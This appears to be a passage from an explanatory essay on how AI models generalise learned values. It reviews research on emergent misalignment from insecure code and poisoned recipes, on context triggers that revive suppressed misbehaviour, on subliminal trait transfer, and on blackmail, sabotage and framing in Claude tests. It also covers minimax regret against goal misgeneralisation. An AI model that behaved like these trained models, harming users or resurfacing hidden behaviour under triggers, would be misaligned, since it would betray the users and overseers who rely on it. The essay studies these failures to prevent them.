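The model partly learns to misbehave when it sees the added text, but what the text leads it to expect also matters. If only the text's presence mattered, any fixed text should work. A meaningless string didn't, and neither did a placebo instruction that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaws in the code. Tan and colleagues also taught a smaller model to associate "You are Bob" with speaking Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. A similar association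 between "You are Alice" and writing in capitals had a weaker effect.

Dubiński and colleagues found that the suppressed behaviour often returns when a prompt resembles the training data:

- GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 per cent when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 per cent.
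- Other models learned to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would, and 31 per cent of the time they gave Hitler as their name. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to almost nothing in most runs. When the instruction was present, the rate was nearly 100 per cent, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behaviour back in many cases.
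- GPT-4o learned from a set of recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. It answered ordinary questions normally. But 8.7 per cent of its replies were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and none were when the user was bored on a road trip.

The last model seems to have learned something like "harmful where fish are involved and helpful elsewhere". This has the same form as "wrong-for-now", with fish in place of midnight. But the generalisation is not perverse here, because the training data included recipes for both fish and other dishes, and only the fish recipes were bad.

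The boundary of a learned behaviour can also depend more on an instruction's words than on its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token for a "quarantine" setting in which misbehaviour was expected. On one set of tests, the misalignment rate was 0.21 by default and 0.51 when the prompt placed the model in quarantine. Instructions saying the model was not in quarantine often triggered misbehaviour too, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

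Inoculation would help a trainer who had only examples of harmful lies and wanted a machine to learn that the harm made them wrong. The trainer could put "This judge condemns every lie" before each verdict during training and leave it out afterward. If the method worked as it did for Spanish, the machine would attribute less of the wrongness to lying and would be more likely to excuse the guest. But it might go back to condemning harmless lies whenever a user mentioned a judge.

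### Removing a concept during training

Helena Casademunt and colleagues changed the concepts available to the model while it learned. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, looks for directions in a model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. If v is such a direction, with length 1, and h is the model's list of activations at some point, the method replaces h with

h − (h · v)v

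throughout fine-tuning. This removes the part of h that lies along v, so the model has to learn the task without it. Testers then use the model without the replacement.

The two-feature machine illustrates what to expect. If we remove "harmful" and keep the judges' verdicts the same, the machine can fit them only by giving "lie" the full weight, so it condemns the guest. If we remove "lie" instead, it excuses the guest.

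According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that finding the concepts can require training an extra network for each model and having people interpret its features. It recommends a simpler remedy, stopping the training early, which it tested on a much wider range of models. The method worked less well in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used it against the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations and found that much of the bias remained.

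The reduction might have nothing to do with the concept, because removing any part of a network could interfere with learning. Nadaf tested this with a related method. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and used the differences in activations to identify a small set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

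| Change to Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same training with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| The same training with the reckless–cautious directions removed | 0.0% |
| No training on bad advice, with those directions added at the strongest usable dose | 45.4% |

Removing arbitrary directions clearly does not have this effect. But the model that avoided broad misalignment also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on: its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf measured both results on the same scale of alignment, so they are not independent. The removed directions may represent a general tendency that spreads from one topic to others, or they may be needed to give bad advice at all. The experiment shows that these directions matter, but it does not show that they separate the general tendency from the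 narrow one.

Other results suggest that there is no single concept of misalignment to remove. When Li and colleagues took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model away from the "misaligned" direction while it trained on bad medical advice, and the rate rose from about 24 to 50 per cent. Unlike removal, pushing can take the model's component along the direction past zero and make it negative.

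### The same numbers and a different learner

In subliminal learning, the effect of the same training data depends on which model is trained on it. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They removed anything that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes students that named the cat as their favourite animal and began answers with "Purrfect!" The students had started from the same model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student started from different weights.

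A short calculation shows why the starting point could matter. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights θ, and that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any set of prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by approximately Jd, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. The student now takes a small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. With squared error and learning rate r, its weights change by

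r JᵀJd

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by d entry by entry and add up the products. The total is r|Jd|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst neither towards nor away from them, although the prompts have nothing to do with cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the same change d may do something quite different to it. The calculation covers only a small first step and assumes that the student sees the teacher's full outputs, whereas in the experiments it saw samples of them.

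*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a preference for cats, dogs or tigers would transfer between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, in either direction. None of the six combinations showed a clear effect. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers chose tigers 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent before training.

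Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared starting point. They used versions of the small model Pythia-160M that differed in their starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the preferred animal a higher probability than every control student did.

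| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect was far weaker when the models did not start from the same weights, but it still produced many more successes than chance would. Shared starting weights therefore greatly strengthen the effect but are not required for it, at least in small models.

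The failed transfers between OLMo and Qwen are evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that the numbers contain a hidden message any capable reader could decode. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) provides further evidence against it, reporting that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. But Tang and colleagues generated new lists that matched only how often the teacher used each number, and these kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia and between 5 and 36 per cent in OLMo. Number frequencies therefore carry some of the signal, though their effect still depends on the student model. Low-rank training can't fully explain the transfer, because Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained every weight.

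None of this requires the student to have a concept of cats. The calculation with J would work for any trait, even one that no predicate describes, and weights alone might explain the experimental results. There are some signs that concepts affect the result, since Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. Subliminal learning is thus strong evidence that the same data can lead learners to different conclusions, but weaker evidence that their predicates cause the difference.

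### Verdicts with reasons

The learner of moral verdicts was never told why the judges condemned an act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to include reasons in training. The Anthropic researchers worked mostly with the company's older model Claude Sonnet 4 and put it in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training.

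| Extra training | Amount of text (millions of tokens) | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

In the last kind of training, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, so the examples resemble the test much less. They still worked as well as a set of texts about similar situations that was 28 times as large. They also improved results on a broader automated audit, whereas training on cases like the test had suppressed misconduct on the test without reducing misalignment on separate audits.

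The reasons given for verdicts can distinguish two rules that agree on every verdict. Suppose a judge condemns three acts, all of them harmful lies, so the verdicts fit both "harmful acts are wrong" and "lies are wrong". Suppose also that a judge who cares about harm mentions an injury in 90 per cent of explanations, and a judge who cares about honesty does so in 30 per cent. Each explanation that mentions an injury then triples the odds of the harm rule over the honesty rule, and three such explanations multiply the odds by 27.

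The rival explanation is that the more effective training sets were simply better written. Kutasov and colleagues can rule out the number of examples as the cause, because a comparison with 8,000 conversations in each set gave similar results, but they can't rule out the quality of the writing. To make the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent, but the rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. A stricter test would keep the advice fixed and replace the reasons with irrelevant ones that were equally well written.

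Other results in the study suggest that the original model had learned its good conduct under a narrow description. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools such as an email program. Adding descriptions of tools to those conversations improved its behaviour in the tests, even though the tools were useless for the requests. Both findings would make sense if the model had learned how Claude behaves in a chat but less about how an AI should behave elsewhere. But more varied training often helps neural networks in general, which could also explain the result with tools.

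Training with reasons has not solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods can't replace well-designed training by reward, and that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would still do harm. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on cases like the test. It hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Good conduct spread little here, whereas a few thousand pieces of bad code can affect answers about history and medicine, partly because the two are judged by different standards. Researchers count misconduct as having spread if it appears in a few per cent of unrelated answers, but good conduct that failed in a few per cent of new situations would count as having generalised badly.

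## Ways to make machines extend values as people do

Inoculation, concept ablation and training with reasons all change what a model learns from a fixed range of cases. Developers can also widen that range, change how the machine represents acts, hope that machines will arrive at human concepts unaided, or build a machine that consults a person when its candidate rules give different answers.

### Cases that separate the rules

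If a machine has seen only harmful lies and harmless truths, developers can show it some harmless lies. But if these examples are rare, the machine may still misjudge such cases, because developers usually stop training a network once its average score is good enough.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when a trained agent can end up pursuing the wrong goal. They consider a proxy goal that calls for the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations. A situation is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly in it and still do badly on the true goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training may stop once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing situations in training is at most ε, some policy passes training and then pursues the proxy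 goal wherever developers deploy it. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to find that policy.

Their alternative to the average score is minimax regret. An agent's regret in a situation is the best score any policy could get there minus the agent's score. The goal of minimax regret training is to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible.

Suppose the trainers care only about harm, and one in a hundred of the acts used in training is a harmless lie. The rest are harmful lies and harmless truths. Each correct verdict scores 1.

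| Learned rule | Average score | Largest regret on any kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful acts are wrong" | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Lies are wrong" | 0.99 | 1 |

Trainers could end up with either rule if they accept any average above 0.98, but only with the first if they require the largest regret to be below 0.02.

By a second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum scores within ε of the best possible under any new mixture of the same situations. If an agent can tell which situation it is in, some policy does as well as possible in all of them, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each situation, and therefore in any mixture. The proof does not depend on the proxy goal, so developers need not guess what it is.

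Maximising the lowest score would not give the same protection. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so every policy scores zero in them. A search for low scores would keep selecting those mazes, even though their regret is zero because no policy could do better.

No one can check every situation in a large environment, so the experiments used an adversary, a program that collects situations with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The agent was a mouse in one of three grid-worlds. A basic adversary reused randomly sampled mazes, and a more flexible one also made small edits to them. The last column shows roughly how common distinguishing mazes had to be before ordinary training on the average score produced the intended goal.

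| World | Mazes that distinguish the goals | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | the cheese is somewhere else | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | the cheese and the dish are apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | there are more keys than chests | 10% |

In the first world, every version of regret-based training succeeded with a share of 1 per cent. When the flexible adversary could calculate the best possible score, it succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, down to one maze in 100,000. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's best past result, it did worse than ordinary training in the world of keys and chests. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing mazes, so the agent seldom got a high score by luck and the adversary underestimated what was possible. The adversary would make the same error with a machine that has condemned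 every lie. That machine has never scored a point on a harmless lie, so the adversary would estimate its regret there as zero.

The method needs a supply of distinguishing cases. The adversary succeeded even when training started with none, provided the edits could create them. If the edits could not, there were none for it to find. Someone must therefore think of these cases or provide a process that can generate them, and the predicates built into that process limit what it can generate. For example, a program that varies the speaker, the listener and the topic but always includes an injury will never produce the lie about the soup.

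The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing cases. In a maze, it is easy to see whether the mouse has reached the cheese. For moral verdicts, the adversary would look for acts on which the machine and the judges disagree. If the judges were wrong about those acts, training would concentrate on their mistakes.

### Representations that match people's

A learner that groups acts as people do might need fewer of these cases. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. They show that a machine that infers people's values from their behaviour can make systematic errors if it ignores those concepts. For example, an observer with no concept of politeness might conclude that a guest who is being polite about dull soup loves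 it. The researchers propose inferring concepts and values together.

Similarity can carry a verdict from one act to another in a standard method called Gaussian process regression. Score "wrong" as 1 and "acceptable" as −1, and suppose the learner has heard one verdict on a harmful lie and one on a harmless truth. Let s be the similarity of the guest's lie to the harmful lie, t its similarity to the harmless truth, and u the similarity of those two acts to each other, where an act's similarity to itself is 1. The method's prediction for the guest is

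(s − t)/(1 − u)

Whether the machine condemns the guest depends only on which known act the flattery resembles more. The similarity between the two known acts changes the size of the prediction but not its sign. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) reports a related result in a more general setting: errors about how new acts resemble old ones do more damage than errors about how the old ones resemble each other.

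One experiment tested the idea on 50 short descriptions of acts, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Two hundred people rated the similarity of pairs of acts, and another two hundred scored the acts from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and compassion. An artificial agent received a table of similarities and learned one scale by choosing among 25 of the acts and seeing noisy scores for its choices. It then made 1,000 choices among the other 25 without further feedback.

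The tables came from twenty language models, none of which agreed closely with people (the highest rank correlation was 0.40). Agents generally chose better among the unseen acts when their table was closer to people's. The rank correlation between a table's agreement with people and the agent's average score was 0.63 for morality and 0.41 for honesty. Closer agreement did not help for a scale of how difficult each act was.

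The most informative result comes from agents that received people's similarity ratings. A control group received a table that compared acts only by description length. A choice counted as bad if the act scored below 50.

| Scale | Bad choices in 1,000, people's similarities | Bad choices in 1,000, similarity of length |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 430 |
| Morality | 18 | 438 |
| Honesty | 75 | 547 |
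| Compassion | 410 | 562 |

People's similarity judgements helped on all four scales, but the agents still made a bad choice about compassion two times in five. A lack of good options doesn't explain this, because the same kind of agent made only 57 bad choices about compassion during the learning phase. An agent that judges similarity as people do can therefore still fail to extend moral values as they do. A rating of overall similarity combines many ways acts can be alike, and compassion may depend on a few that contribute little to the total.

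Even a perfect table determines only how the machine extends a verdict. People may extend it some other way, for example by asking whether the cook would have minded. Close agreement with people's similarity ratings may also be unnecessary. In another test, Wynn and colleagues had nine language models choose acts directly from the descriptions, and most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run. These included GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose similarity ratings correlated with people's at only 0.40 and 0.36. Developers had already trained most of these models on human preferences, which probably explains much of their success.

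Researchers can also change a network's representation to fit people's. A vision model turns each image into a point in a space where similar items, such as two sheep, lie close together (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) started with people's answers about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They adjusted one model's space with a linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, until its distances reproduced people's choices and their uncertainty about them. They then used this "teacher" model to pick the odd one out in a very large number of new triplets, and trained other models on the results.

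Such a transformation can stretch some directions relative to others, so it could set the scales for deception and harm, which convexity does not determine. However, it could not add a distinction that the model does not encode.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the retrained models against new judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority's choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time. After training, they matched it 66 to 69 per cent of the time, more often than a typical participant did (62 per cent). One model had placed lizards near plants with a similar colour or texture, and training moved them closer to other animals. The new representations also helped with other tasks, such as classifying images after seeing one example of each class, where 32 of 40 comparisons showed an improvement.

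This is strong evidence that human similarity judgements can improve generalisation, but only for pictures of things. The method does not account for context, which often matters in moral comparisons. For example, flattering a cook at dinner may seem quite different from flattering them in a job reference.

### Moral similarity and its measurement

Moral similarity judgements have some shared structure. Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, asked 475 engineering students to rate the moral similarity of every pair of cases in a set of ten, which included internet censorship in China and the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The students also chose which of five principles, such as fairness or precaution, should apply to each case. Verheyen and Peterson then used statistical scaling to turn the ratings into a map, with similar cases placed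 closer together. Students tended to apply the same principle to cases they had rated as similar, and the five principles were recognisable as regions of the map, even for students to whom the principles were new.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected to an earlier version of the project because one person might compare cases by their consequences and another by their fairness, which would make the average of the two meaningless. Verheyen and Peterson answer that the averages are very reliable, since two halves of the sample gave almost the same results. This rules out that the ratings were noise. It is weaker evidence that individuals agree, because two large groups with the same mixture of opinions will also have similar averages.

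Their analysis allows for disagreement by letting each person weight the dimensions of the common map differently. Two people could agree about where deception and harm lie on the map and still disagree about which known case the guest's lie is nearer to, because one gives more weight to deception. A machine that matched the average might match neither of them.

Peterson and Gärdenfors propose using such spaces to measure how well a machine's values align with people's. Each moral principle covers a region containing the cases that are closer to its typical examples than to those of any other principle. Researchers can compare the machine's regions with people's, which could reveal a mismatch before anyone deploys the machine. But the result depends on which cases they compare. If harmless lies make up one case in a hundred, a machine that misjudges all of them could still score 99 per cent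 on a measure that counts cases equally.

### Whether machines will converge on human concepts

All this effort might be unnecessary if capable learners come to share the same concepts anyway. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many kinds of learner will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts, because only a little information about a thing matters to what happens far away from it. For example, almost any learner predicting how a gas will push a piston does well to track pressure and temperature and ignore the individual molecules.

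In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that as neural networks become more capable, they will increasingly represent the same things as similar, because all their data come from the same world. The main evidence was a comparison of language models with vision models. The better language models, despite having learned from text, more closely matched the vision models in which things they represented as similar, though the match was still weak in absolute terms.

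The odd-one-out experiments give reason to doubt that convergence has already happened. Vision models trained on different objectives organised the same images differently, and became much more alike only after Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained them all towards human judgements. On broad categories, one ordinary image classifier matched people only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Two much larger systems, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, but much worse than the retrained ones. Newer systems may have narrowed the gap.

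Several of the original models came close to people on triplets that tested the boundary between two categories. The successful ones had learned from human labels or captions, so they may have taken the boundaries from people rather than converged on them by finding them in the world. Either source would be enough for a developer who wants a machine to recognise a dog.

Concepts such as "lie" and "harm" are probably among the easier ones for language models to learn, because a model can hardly predict what people write about right and wrong without something like them. But a model can have a concept without using it in its goals, just as a con artist may understand honesty better than most of the people he cheats. GPT-4o could surely distinguish poison from food when it learned from the poisoned fish recipes, but some of its later answers were still harmful.

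If all capable learners found predicates such as "paired" and "wrong-for-now" unnatural, their convergence would rule out many strange extensions of learned values. It would not determine whether a value should be extended using the concept of lying or the concept of harm, since people use both to judge one another.

### Keeping several extensions open

A learner can avoid committing to one rule when the evidence supports several. Armstrong calls this approach concept extrapolation. His group tried it on CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end ran past it when it was elsewhere. Their algorithm also received levels with the coin in random places, but without rewards. It used these levels to search for reward functions that fitted all the rewarded levels but disagreed about the new ones. It found two, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand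 end.

The agent could then act prudently and pursue both. Or it could show a person one picture for each reward function, of a situation that scored highly under it, and ask which was better. One answer was enough to choose between the functions. The ordinary agent did slightly better than a baseline that just moved and jumped to the right. The prudent agent's advantage over that baseline was twice as large, and the advantage of the agent that asked was more than four times as large. On the figures from the rerun described earlier, the prudent agent would have got the coin about 63 per cent of the time and the agent that asked over 70 per cent.

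The algorithm could also separate the candidates when one was much simpler than the other. In one test, every smiling face in the labelled data had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. A network with a strong preference for simple features would probably learn only the colours, but the algorithm found both the colour distinction and the facial one.

In the running example, the system would keep both "lies are wrong" and "harmful acts are wrong" after the twenty verdicts. When the guest's lie comes up, the two rules conflict, so the system asks the judges whether it is wrong to praise a dull soup to please the cook. If they say no, it drops "lies are wrong". If no judge is available and the system is itself the guest, it can still act prudently by thanking the cook for their trouble, which is neither a lie nor harmful.

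A system should ask about a case when its expected loss from judging the case itself is greater than the loss from asking. Suppose a wrong verdict is a loss of 1 and a question is a loss of 0.1. A system that gives probability p to the guest's lie being wrong expects to lose 1 − p by condemning it and p by excusing it, so it should ask if p is between 0.1 and 0.9. Carnap's c* gave three learners different probabilities from the same twenty verdicts, and those probabilities determine which of them should ask.

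| Predicates | Probability that the lie is wrong | Expected loss from the better guess | Asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lie", "wrong" | 11/12 | about 0.08 | no |
| "harmful", "wrong" | 1/12 | about 0.08 | no |
| "lie", "harmful", "wrong" | 1/2 | 0.50 | yes |

The first two learners most need to ask, but neither does so. The method works only if the system can represent both candidate rules. A system with no feature for harm cannot form the rule "harmful acts are wrong", so it finds no disagreement and confidently condemns the guest. A very uneven prior has a similar effect. The learner with Solomonoff's machine B could represent both rules, but it gave the harm rule a probability of about one in a million, so the expected benefit of asking would have been too small to justify the question.

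A system could instead ask for guidance whenever a situation is unfamiliar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and then pay to consult an expert. They suggest that such methods may be needed when no distinguishing case is available before deployment. A system like this needs no list of candidate rules, but it needs a measure of unfamiliarity, which again depends on the features it uses. It may also ask needless questions, for example about a harmful lie concerning a kind of car that did not exist during training. The case is new, but both moral rules condemn the lie.

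A system that considered every possible rule would have to ask too many questions. Ten yes-or-no predicates distinguish 1,024 kinds of act. If the verdicts so far cover only two kinds, a system that treats the rest as unrelated would have to ask about the other 1,022. If it considers only the ten rules that each use one predicate, four well-chosen questions are enough, but it will miss any rule that combines two. The system's questions therefore still depend on an inductive bias.

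The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "May a guest deceive the cook?" and "May a guest be kind about the soup?" describe the same remark, but people might answer them differently. The CoinRun agent avoided this problem by showing pictures, but a picture of the dinner would not show that the guest was lying. So the system has to describe the act in words, and it should mention both the deception and the absence of harm.
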